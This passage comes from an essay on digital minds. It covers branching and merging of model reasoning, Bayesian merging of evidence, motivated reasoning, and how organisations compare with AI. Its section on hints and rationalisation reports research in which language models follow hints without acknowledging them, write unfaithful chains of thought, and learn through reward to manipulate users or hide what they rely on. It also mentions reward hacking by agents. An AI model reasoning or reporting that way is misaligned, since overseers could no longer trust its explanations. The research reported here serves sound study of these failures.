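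The models needed no extra training. Two workers wrote tokens nearly twice as fast as one, and four wrote them 3.2 to 3.6 times as fast. They did not solve problems that much faster, because some of what they wrote was redundant, but on hard mathematics problems they still tended to reach the right answer in fewer steps than a single worker. Every thousand tokens, the system prompted a randomly chosen worker to check whether it was repeating another's work, and the worker often, but not always, detected the repetition. The smallest models tested strayed from the task. *LaneRoPE* (2026) describes another such system, which tells each worker to keep checking what the others are writing.

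*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to newer models and to tasks such as following live video. In one design, a "thinker" works on a problem while a "writer" reads its unfinished notes and keeps the user informed. When several threads read one another while they write, the shared memory ends up in a state that no single sequence of reading and writing could have produced, but the models can still make sense of it. This is probably the closest existing example of Yudkowsky's blurred line between a group and an individual. The models could not yet reliably set up such threads themselves.

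Reading another branch's thoughts can also make a branch forget its own. *Octopus* (Sha, Li and Zhao, 2026) studied this in models that combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress everything the model has read into a summary of fixed size. It compared ways of passing on information at 366 points where one branch had consulted another. When the other branch's text was pasted in, 57.9% of the reading branch's next replies continued the other branch's task, because the pasted text had crowded out the reading branch's own context in the recurrent summary. When the same material was available only to the attention layers, the rate fell to 2.7%, and the reading branch kept about 92% of the useful information.

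Sha and colleagues then trained a small model to fork, consult other branches and abandon dead ends, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It correctly answered 48.3% of a set of difficult search questions, compared with 44.9% for a single agent trained in the same way with a much longer context window. Without forking, the trained model's score fell to 30.2%. Removing its ability to consult other branches lowered its score by only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance, so the branches seldom needed each other's findings before the end on this task.

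A larger model used the same operations without any training in them and scored 64.9%. When it instead picked one answer from seven independent runs, with about the same amount of computing, it scored 52.7%. This is good evidence that dividing one line of thought can achieve more than running separate copies.

Some of the benefit may come from starting each task in a clean workspace rather than from thinking about several things at once. In 26 of 48 test runs, the small model forked one task at a time and used each new branch this way. A person does much the same by turning to a fresh sheet of paper.

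### What merging loses

The simplest way to rejoin branches is for each to write a summary. Summaries are short and people can check them, but a branch has to guess what the others will need. In Countdown, a failed thread returns nothing about what it tried, so the main thread could send another thread down the same path. Zhang and colleagues keep the text of every trial, including the failures, which fills the context window sooner.

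Caches let a model merge branches without summarizing them. In *ParaThinker*, the model writes its final answer while attending to the saved caches of all the branches. This keeps details that a summary might omit, but the model has to find them among everything else, and models often use long inputs badly.

None of these methods changes the model's weights. If branches had learned new skills through training, one could try to combine them by averaging their weights. This can work when the branches started from the same model and their weights have not diverged far. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged several versions of an image-recognition model, each trained further with different settings, and found that the resulting model often performed better than the best single version.

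Averaging can also destroy what both branches know. A tiny model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. If one branch has weights 4 and 1 and the other has 1 and 4, both multiply the input by 4. The averaged weights are 2.5 and 2.5, so the merged model multiplies the input by 6.25. It gets the wrong answer because the branches stored the right one in different ways. The neural connections of two people would differ far more than these weights do.

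If two branches are merged by averaging their weights, a fact that only one branch learned may fade, because averaging halves the weight change that stored it. The averaged weights also don't record which branch learned what, so the merged mind might hold a belief strongly without being able to find out whether both branches reached it independently or read it in the same place.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

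Rejoining branches of a mind is harder than creating them. Suppose a mind is looking for the cause of a software fault and puts the odds that the database is to blame at 1:4, a probability of 20%. It then splits into two branches. One reads the error logs and finds evidence that is four times as likely if the database is to blame as if it is not. The other reads the program code and finds independent evidence that is three times as likely if the database is to blame.

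Under Bayes' rule, each branch multiplies its odds by the strength of its evidence. The first ends at 4:4, or even odds, and the second at 3:4, so neither thinks the database is probably the cause. A mind that had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the original odds by 4 and by 3 and get 12:4, or 3:1.

| How the branches are merged | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply all the evidence to the original odds | 1/4 × 4 × 3 | 3:1 | 75% |
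| Multiply the branches' conclusions | 1 × 3/4 | 3:4 | 43% |
| Average the branches' probabilities | (50% + 43%) / 2 | 13:15 | 46% |

Multiplying the conclusions gives the wrong answer because each already includes the original odds of 1:4, so the merged mind counts its initial doubt twice. Averaging also fails, because the average lies between the two conclusions and the right answer here is above both. A vote would reject the database too, because neither branch favours it. To correct the multiplication, the mind has to divide by the original odds once for every branch after the first. With two branches, this gives 1 × 3/4 ÷ 1/4 = 3, or odds of 3:1.

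That correction is enough only if the branches read different things. Suppose both also read the same bug report, which has a strength of 2. Their odds are now 2:1 and 3:2, and the corrected formula gives 2 × 3/2 ÷ 1/4 = 12. The right answer is 1/4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 6, because the report should count once. The branches can't detect the overlap from their conclusions alone, so each has to keep a list of what it has read. If they read each other's work, they also have to record which opinions came from the other branch. Otherwise a guess could pass back and forth between them and look better supported each time.

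Programmers face the same problem when two people edit copies of one file. Version-control software compares both copies with the original to find what each person changed. If both changed the same line in different ways, someone has to choose between the changes. Branches of a mind would conflict in the same way whenever they revised the same plan differently, or when one came to like a colleague whom the other came to distrust. Merging the branches of an upload would require some way to resolve these conflicts, and no formula like Bayes' rule exists for most of what a person learns in a day.

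### Would experience split too?

Parfit also considered a more drastic case, in which surgeons move each half of his brain into a different body. As with Ana's two identical copies, neither of the people who wake up has a better claim to be the original. He concluded that neither is him, but that he would still keep what matters in survival. If that is right, a branch that expects to rejoin has even less to fear. Ana's copy lost its memories of the day when it ended at five o'clock, but a branch that rejoined her would pass its memories on to her.

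Philosophers disagree about whether an uploaded branch would be conscious. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with parts that do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. It seems unlikely that consciousness would vanish with the replacement of a single neuron. If it faded slowly, the person would go on sincerely saying that nothing had changed while being badly wrong about their own experience. He thinks it more likely that consciousness would remain throughout, and that a good enough upload would be conscious. Some philosophers reject this because they believe consciousness requires a living brain.

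If the argument works, it applies to each branch of a divided upload, since each has a complete working mind. There would then be two streams of experience until the branches rejoined. This differs from the case of a split-brain patient, whose hemispheres still share many connections.

Chalmers is less sure about who an upload would be. If scanning leaves Dave's brain unharmed, both the biological BioDave and the uploaded DigiDave exist, and it is natural to think that BioDave is the original. Under one theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. That would be BioDave while he exists, or DigiDave if the scan destroys the brain. Two branches of one upload would be equally closely connected to the mind that divided, so the theory would not identify either as the survivor.

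The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2006 paper, *Quantity of Experience*, that two brains in exactly the same state produce twice as much experience as one. In a large enough universe, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so if duplicates added nothing, relieving someone's pain would not reduce the amount of pain in the world. Branches with different tasks stop being duplicates almost immediately, so his argument matters mainly for identical copies running in step.

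Nobody knows whether language models experience anything, or even what would count as one individual. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers considers several candidates, including the model itself and the thread of a single conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has pointed out that successive replies in one conversation may come from different data centres. If the individual is the model, forking does not change the number of individuals. If it is the conversation, a fork turns one individual into two with the same past, and a merge gives those two the same future.

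Most of the benefits to problem-solving are the same whether the branches amount to one subject, several or none. They still finish sooner, explore more approaches and keep their mistakes out of each other's workspace, and a correct merge of the evidence about the database still gives odds of 3:1. But an upload deciding whether to split would have good reason to care which of these views is right, because if the merge failed, one of the branches might have to be deleted or go on living as a separate person.

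## Freedom from rationalisation

A mind that merges its branches' findings correctly can still go wrong if each branch looked only for the evidence it hoped to find, as people often do. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion by something other than evidence, such as loyalty or pride. It often leads people to rationalise, or invent reasons for a conclusion after reaching it. In 2001, Yudkowsky listed freedom from rationalising among a seed AI's advantages. He also gave an evolutionary argument that artificial minds would not have the bias behind it.

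### Four would-be chiefs

Yudkowsky imagines four equally able people who want to be chief, twenty thousand years ago:

- One says openly that he wants the perks.
- Another wants to help the tribe, and expects to do about as well as anyone else.
- A third wants to help the tribe, and honestly but wrongly expects to do far better than the others.
- The last wants the perks, but lies and says she expects to do better than the others.

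Someone who openly seeks power for the perks gives others no reason to support him, and someone who judges himself modestly has nothing special to promise. A liar can promise a lot, but people have evolved to detect lies. Someone who overrates himself can promise just as much without lying, so he wins the most support. If support helps people survive and have children, people will evolve to overrate themselves, to believe sincerely that they seek power for the good of others, and to accept claims more readily when those claims favour them.

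Sotala cites similar ideas from the biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist Robert Kurzban. Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, since someone who believes a falsehood shows no signs of lying. Kurzban compares the part of the mind that explains our actions to a government's press secretary, who can defend a policy more convincingly if he doesn't know the real reasons for it.

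Yudkowsky thought that an artificial mind would have no such bias, because complex mental machinery does not appear in source code by chance. If something did distort an AI's beliefs, it would be as likely to favour "an arbitrarily selected tadpole" as the AI itself. (He made an exception for faults such as wireheading, which involve something inside the AI.) To recreate the human bias, developers would have to evolve AIs under three conditions:

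- social situations, in which the AIs can compete and co-operate;
- political situations, in which they can lie or tell the truth;
- outward signs of belief that are hard to fake, as facial expressions are in people.

He wrote that this "couldn't happen by accident".

One weakness of the argument is that people are poor at detecting lies. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed many experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If lies are that hard to spot, a liar should do nearly as well as someone who believes his own promises. But most of these experiments involved strangers with little at stake, while members of a tribe know one another for years.

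In a more direct test of the argument in 2019, the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele told some participants that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well on an intelligence test. These participants became more confident that they had done well, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. This shows that the mechanism exists today, though not that the bias evolved because of it.

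### How much people bend the evidence

In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 93% of American participants and 69% of Swedish participants said they were more skilful than the median driver in their group. At most half can be right, although some may have had different ideas of good driving.

Studies of how people judge evidence are more relevant to solving problems. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better conducted, even though the researchers varied which method went with which result. Some of this may have been reasonable, since anyone with good evidence for a view should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it.

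In 2013, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results and asked what it showed. They told some people that the results came from a test of a skin cream, and others that they came from a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. The numbers were the same in both versions, and finding the right answer required comparing proportions. In the handgun version, people who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. For people who were poor with numbers, the gap was 25 points. Later studies have had mixed results on whether skill with numbers makes the bias worse.

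There is little sign that greater intelligence removes motivated reasoning. Sotala cites evidence that some other biases, such as overconfidence, are weaker in more intelligent people, which suggests that more computing power might reduce them. Motivated reasoning may be different, because a cleverer person is better at finding faults in unwelcome evidence.

### Is the bias useful?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. On this view, one-sided reasoning is no more a defect than a lawyer's one-sided speech, as long as someone else argues the other side. People can be lazy about their own arguments because a listener will object to the weak ones, but they need to judge other people's arguments strictly to avoid being misled.

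Results from a well-known puzzle support this. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

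Mercier and colleagues later combined the theory with choice blindness, the method in which people defend choices they never made. They asked participants to justify their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them one of their own justifications as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, a mind that stopped taking sides might lose something. Two people who each look hard for arguments on one side may together find more arguments than two people who each look half-heartedly on both. A stubborn defender can also preserve a good idea that everyone else has given up on.

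But the theory also implies that one-sided reasoning does harm when nobody disagrees, and a baseline human reasoning alone has nobody to disagree with them. A digital mind could keep the benefits of one-sided reasoning by having one copy argue for each side and another judge the result. The advocates would not have to believe what they argued, which people find difficult. In a study of debating competitions, debaters randomly assigned to a side came to believe in it more. A digital mind could discard the advocates' contexts afterwards so their enthusiasm did not affect later work. However, the copies would share many blind spots, and psychologists have found that people appointed to play devil's advocate tend to improve a group's thinking less than people who really disagree.

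### Hints that models follow but do not mention

Language models are a test of Yudkowsky's prediction. They have no tribal ancestors, but they learn from human writing, and developers usually train them further by rewarding answers that judges approve of.

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that favours one of the options. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, did this with three small open models: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They used four sets of questions, covering general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier reply, or a label in the question's formatting that marked one option as correct. They then sorted the answers like this, where the hint favours B:

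| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

Very few answers fell outside these categories. Models seldom switched to an option the hint didn't favour, so random variation can't explain most of the switches. The answer in the model's own earlier reply was the most effective hint and the label was the least effective. The models switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, where they could calculate the answer.

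The model's chain of thought often contained arguments for the new answer but no mention of the hint. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it leaves out or misstates what influenced the answer.

Following a hint can be reasonable, since an expert's opinion is evidence, and a label that marks the right answer is even better evidence if it is genuine. But it is wrong to present the answer as the result of independent reasoning, because a reader may then count the expert's opinion twice, once from the expert and once from the model.

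Larger models also leave out their hints. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through problems at length before answering. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and a judge model decided whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate varied from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and larger models were not clearly more open about it. It also depended on the hint:

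| Hint | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Young left out the sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options. The models were least open about social influences, which a person might also be embarrassed to admit. But the figures depend on the counting method. A looser method, which mainly searched for key words, put the rate for the professor at 97.3%. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without saying they had relied on him.

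DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of its hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit and partly because his judge was more generous. Such rates are therefore better for comparing models within one experiment than for measuring how honest a model is in general.

In a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. This looks less like sincere rationalisation than like withholding a known reason. The final answers may also have omitted the hint for brevity, since the instructions asked only for a choice between four options.

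### Answers settled in advance

An unfaithful chain of thought might still contain real reasoning, so to show that a model is rationalising, researchers need evidence that its answer was fixed before it wrote the reasons.

Mirtaheri and Belkin recorded each model's activations just before it wrote its first word of reasoning, then trained a classifier on them to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. They used only cases where the chain of thought did not mention the hint. Given one randomly chosen case where the model switched and one where it did not, the classifier had a 65% to 82% chance of ranking the first higher. Guessing would give 50%.

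The activations therefore predict, imperfectly, whether the model will accept a hint. But the classifier might be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision, since a model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to accept a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features the classifier relies on, or whether those features cause the model to switch its answer.

They also tracked the hint through the chain of thought. In one example from Qwen, a classifier identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, then rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it prepared to answer. However, the hinted option was often just as easy to detect when the model went on to reject it.

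Changing the activations provides stronger evidence. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on yes-or-no questions without hints. They averaged the activations that came before "yes" answers and those that came before "no" answers, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting vector predicted most answers very well before the model had written any reasoning. It did worst on logic puzzles, where the models gained most from writing out their reasoning. One model got 65.4% of the puzzles right without a chain of thought and 89.6% with one, so it was probably working out many of the answers as it wrote.

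Next, the researchers added the vector to the activations while the model was reasoning, much as Lindsey did to inject concepts. This often reversed the answer, and did so more reliably than adding a random vector of the same size. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, and it correctly answered no. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it changed its answer and justified the new one by writing that Messi is a basketball player.

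In other cases the model reasoned correctly but ignored its reasoning. One model worked out that a sports car was the oldest of three vehicles, then agreed that it was the newest. In a sample of 200 reversed answers, a judge model found 47 that followed from invented facts, 40 that did not follow from true facts, and 108 where the model invented facts and the answer still did not follow from them. This last number is high, which suggests that strong pushes also damaged the models' reasoning. Cox and colleagues note that they were still adding the vector when the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

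Replacing the chain of thought with three dots usually made little difference to the models' answers. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers to questions about anachronisms.

All five were ordinary chat models. When Cox and colleagues tried the same method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the push was hardly more effective than a random one. They suspect that reasoning models work out more of their answer in the chain of thought. If so, training models to reason at length may reduce one kind of rationalisation, though they tested only one such model. Settling on an answer early is also sensible when the question is easy, since working it out again wastes time.

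Telling a model to ignore an answer does not seem to help. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model questions with their answers and asked it to write reasoning that led from one to the other. They measured the answer's influence by how much it reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token:

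average of [*H*(next token | question, text so far) − *H*(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

Here *H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a higher result means the answer did more to guide the reasoning. When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, it used fewer of the answer's words, but the answer's influence grew. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of something and have to keep checking that they aren't. A better method was to have the model first write an outline of the steps, without the details, and then follow it.

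### Rewarding the conclusion

The hints in these experiments came from the prompt, but training can also give a model a lasting preference for certain conclusions. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models trained this way to please users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models' reasoning consistently justified whatever behaviour had earned high scores, even when this meant misreading the situation.

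*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) studied the effect more systematically. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to comply with harmful requests, and other copies to recommend safe choices, risky choices, immediate rewards or delayed rewards. They then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite behaviour and asked it to reason through them.

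As training went on, the copies followed the principles less and twisted them more. A model trained to prefer immediate rewards set aside a principle about long-term value on the grounds that it might not need the later reward in a year. Another argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness. A larger model scored how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently scored 50 examples, and 46 of those scores were within a point of the larger model's. But each experiment ran only once, and the main version asked the model for its own answer before it considered the principles, which invites rationalisation. The effect was less regular when the prompt just told the model to follow the principles.

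Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness. A man who talks himself into buying an expensive car may report every step of his thinking accurately, so his account is faithful even though his reasoning is motivated. A model that "thinks what it wants to think", as they put it, could also report its reasoning accurately. More faithful chains of thought would expose such reasoning to a careful reader but would not correct it.

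Reward can also teach a model to rely on something it doesn't mention. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning in a setting where hints helped it earn high scores, the model used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Without a hint or reward to favour one side, language models do not necessarily show human-like motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the material from four political experiments that had involved 8,558 people. In one of the original experiments, people who knew they would have to justify their party loyalty moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. None of the models closely matched the pattern of human responses across the experiments. The models still have biases, since several often declined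 to answer and many lean to the left. However, nobody had told the models which party they belonged to, and Pate and colleagues cite other work in which models did show human-like motivated reasoning after researchers gave them a political identity.

### Which part of the argument fails?

By the definitions used here, these models engage in both motivated reasoning and rationalisation, because something other than the evidence steers their conclusions and the reasons they write did not produce those conclusions. They may lack the desire to protect their pride or reputation, which motivates much human rationalisation.

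Mirtaheri and Belkin found that hints about a model's earlier answers were the most effective kind, and Young found that models acknowledged them least. A model that has learned to continue human writing will tend to defend what it appears to have said already, because speakers in that writing seldom contradict themselves without a reason. This would explain the results more simply than a motive to save face. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's version, the user also asked the model to explain its reasoning, which sounds like a request to defend the answer. The difference matters little for problem-solving, because the answer is just as wrong under either explanation.

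Yudkowsky argues that a bias needs a cause, so a mind that never faced the pressures of tribal politics has no reason to favour itself. Howe and Carroll's experiments are consistent with this. They could make a model's reasoning favour safety or risk, depending on which they rewarded.

However, Pate and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. That looks like self-flattery, but models may simply prefer text they find predictable, and they usually find their own the most predictable.

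Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design AI. He considered that they might evolve it instead, but argued that they would have to copy the human environment very closely to get the human bias. In this argument he did not consider training an AI on what people had written. Human writing is full of excuses, partisan arguments and confident explanations of decisions made for other reasons, so a model can learn to produce them without any evolution. Developers then reward answers that please a judge, which closely resembles the contest for the tribe's support. They have partly recreated two of his three conditions, social situations and the chance to lie, without intending to.

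The assumption therefore fails most clearly. But the inference was also too narrow if it meant that only an evolutionary history like ours could make a mind rationalise. Any process that rewards a conclusion without checking how the mind reached it can teach the mind to find reasons for that conclusion.

### What an upload would inherit

An upload would start with the human bias, because the original brain evolved under all three conditions. Removing it would be hard even for an upload who knew how to edit her simulated brain, because she would judge each edit with a biased mind.

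Suppose Ana, the uploaded researcher, edits a copy of herself so that it judges evidence more fairly. The copy concludes that her favourite theory is probably wrong. Ana could take this as a sign that the edit worked or that it damaged the copy's judgement, and her bias would incline her towards the second explanation. Psychologists have found that most people think they are less biased than others, so she might also see little need for such an edit in the first place.

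Ana could get round part of this problem with a test that needs no judgement. She would make two copies from the same saved state and have each read the same study of a new question, with the results reversed for one of them. Each copy would rate the quality of the study's method. Because the copies and the method were identical, a consistent difference over many studies would show that the results were affecting the ratings. On a question where Ana had no earlier evidence, most of the difference would probably be bias. She could then keep whichever edits reduced the difference without making her worse at spotting real flaws. Nobody can run this test on a baseline human, because someone who has read one version of a study can't read the other as if for the first time.

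Ana might still find reasons to reject the result. She would do better to choose the test and the passing mark in advance, or let someone else decide.

She might also have good reason to keep the bias. In Hanson's upload economy, she would compete for investors and employers, and if she sincerely overrated her abilities, she could promise more than a modest rival. Sincere overconfidence would be even more valuable if employers could examine recordings of her simulated brain for signs of lying. Yudkowsky's third condition, that outward signs of belief are hard to fake, would then hold more strongly for uploads than it does for humans.

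### What it would be worth in research

Sotala thought that if human reasoning is strongly biased towards popular or self-serving theories, a mind without this bias could be "immensely more effective" at finding true ones. The gain would depend on the problem. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean rejects an invalid proof however attached its author is to it, but the bias can still affect which ideas a mathematician tries and for how long.

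Suppose a researcher gives a new idea a 50% chance of being right and tests it once a month. Each test fails 80% of the time if the idea is wrong and 40% of the time if it is right, so every failure should halve the odds that the idea is right. After four months of failures, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:16, a probability of about 6%. A researcher who gives up below 10% would stop there.

Suppose a colleague is attached to the idea and explains away most of each failure. She treats a failure as only 1.2 times as likely if the idea is wrong than if it is right, instead of twice as likely. She needs 13 failures in a row to reach the same point, so she spends nine more months on the idea. With ten such ideas over a career, she would lose seven and a half years. The unbiased researcher risks little by stopping early, because a right idea would fail its first four tests only about 2.6% of the time.

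A mind without pride can still stay with a bad idea. Weco's original research agent had no pride, yet it kept refining one early draft. An unbiased mind would still need a good rule for when to abandon an idea.

A digital mind can also check whether an opinion has influenced its answer, even if it isn't unbiased. A person who has heard a professor's opinion can't forget it in order to work out the answer independently. A scaffold can give the same question to a fresh copy of the model without the opinion. If the two answers differ, the opinion probably caused the difference, and the model can then decide how much weight it deserves. This takes one extra run, or several if the model's answers vary. Physicists do something similar when they settle on a method of analysis before looking at their results. An upload could consult a copy of herself made before she formed a view.

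Starting a fresh copy removes only the influences in the prompt. If training has taught a model to prefer a conclusion, that preference is in its weights, and every copy shares it. Howe and Carroll could detect such a preference because they knew what they had rewarded. A mind trained on much of human writing and on millions of human judgements may have picked up preferences that nobody intended, and comparing it with its own copies would not reveal them.

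## Comparison with organised groups of people

People can reduce bias by consulting colleagues and make up for poor memory by keeping records. Groups that do both already handle most hard problems, so some critics think an individual human is the wrong standard for judging digital minds. According to Sotala, Bach argued in a 2010 paper that companies, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, AI would give organisations more power, but not a new kind of power.

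### What organisations can already do

Kuipers (2012) similarly describes corporations as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. An online essay, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, goes further by counting an organisation's information technology as part of its intelligence.

The argument is strongest for work that people can divide. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. AI Impacts' preliminary survey, *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, suggests that in direct competition, groups often beat individuals who are about as intelligent as the group's average member.

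Groups have less of an advantage in a game such as Go. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play it in 2010. The company probably wouldn't play much better than its strongest player, so it would lose to the world champion. In a real chess game in 1999, more than 50,000 people voted on moves against Garry Kasparov, with a day for each move and advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won, though working together had raised ordinary players far above their usual level, and he said he had never put so much effort into a game.

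A company beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol. If AlphaGo counts as part of the company, Bach is right almost by definition, because an organisation can then do anything that a digital mind does for it. It is more useful to compare digital minds with groups of people who have ordinary tools.

### A human substitute for each capability

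Organisations have some substitute for every capability on the early writers' lists.

| Capability | Human substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instant recall | Records, libraries and search engines | Someone has to know what to look for |
| Copying | Hiring and training | Each new person takes years to train |
| Splitting and rejoining | Division of labour, with reports and meetings | Nobody ends up knowing everything the others learned |
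| Self-access | Audits, accounts and minutes | They record decisions better than the reasons for them |
| Freedom from rationalisation | Peer review and open disagreement | Reviewers miss errors and may share the author's bias |
| Self-modification | Reorganisation and new procedures | Each person's brain works as it did before |

Records preserve only what people write down. In the 2000s the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. According to the Government Accountability Office, the agency had kept few records of the process and nearly all the experts had retired or left, so it had to work out how to make the material again. A digital mind's unwritten skills would survive as long as someone kept a copy of its file.

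An organisation can copy a procedure more easily than it can copy a person. A fast-food chain can open thousands of restaurants with staff who couldn't have designed one, because head office has already worked out what each employee should do. This works less well for research, where nobody can write the procedure in advance.

Peer review catches fewer mistakes than people generally think. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent 420 reviewers a medical paper with eight deliberate weaknesses. The 221 who returned a review found two on average. If every reviewer independently had a 25% chance of noticing each weakness, two reviewers together would find 44% of them on average, and eight would find 90%. In practice reviewers tend to miss the same hard-to-spot weaknesses, so adding reviewers would help less than this.

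Reorganisation can produce large gains. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management advice to randomly chosen Indian textile factories. The factories began recording machine breakdowns and tracking their stock, among other changes, and their productivity rose by 17% in the first year. They got more from much the same workers, which is similar to what an agent does when it improves its scaffold. Reorganisation also has the same limit, because better procedures don't make the people who write them more intelligent.

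### Speed, new abilities and size

Sotala accepts that organisations gain parallel speed by adding people. But he replies to Bach that they can't gain serial speed or design new mental modules, and that as they grow they become less efficient and more likely to lose sight of their purpose.

A group can speed up work whose steps must be done in order, but only to a limited extent. Three people working eight-hour shifts can keep such work going around the clock and finish it up to three times as fast as one of them could. Adding more people can't speed it up further, and every handover takes time. A digital mind on a faster computer would not be bound by this threefold limit.

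An organisation can't give its members a new sense. If it buys a radar, the operator still has to look at the screen with ordinary human vision. A digital mind might one day be able to give itself a new sense, but none has designed one yet. Self-modifying agents have mostly improved their tools and procedures, as organisations do.

The evidence on size is mixed. In experiments published in 1913, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that people in groups of eight each pulled a rope about half as hard as they did alone. Communication also becomes harder in larger groups, since ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found in 2016 that output per developer fell as teams grew in 58 open-source software projects. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West found that profit per employee also shrank as the number of employees rose, using data from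 more than 23,000 companies.

But a group can achieve more in total even when each member achieves less. Ringelmann's eight people still pulled about four times as hard as one. In a 2016 experiment by Andrew Mao and colleagues, 47 teams of one to 32 people mapped reports of a natural disaster. Team members put in less effort than people working independently, but the largest teams did better than the same number of independent workers because their members helped one another. Size may also affect the kind of work a team does. Lingfei Wu and colleagues examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found in 2019 that large teams tended to develop existing ideas while small ones more often introduced new ones.

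Teams of AI agents can lose efficiency too, as they did on the Minecraft planning task. The inefficiency of groups is therefore a good reason to prefer one faster mind to a large group, but it doesn't show that a group of AIs will outperform a group of people.

Sotala describes how organisations can lose sight of their purpose when small groups within them pursue their own interests. At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' consent or under false pretences. Copies of an AI would have no bonuses to protect, and if they shared a goal they might avoid free riding. But AI agents also exploit badly chosen targets, as the reward hacking in Weco's experiments showed.

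### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Forecasting allows a direct comparison because people and AI can answer the same questions and be scored on the outcomes. The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with AI systems ("bots"). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers the latest round, which used questions from May to August 2026. The Pros scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

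Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains how Metaculus combined each team's forecasts in the previous round. For a yes-or-no question, it took the median of the members' probabilities. If five forecasters said 55%, 60%, 62%, 65% and 90%, the median would be 62%, and it would stay the same if the 90% were 66%. For a multiple-choice question, Metaculus took the median for each option and scaled the results to add up to 100%. For a question about a number, it averaged the members' probability distributions.

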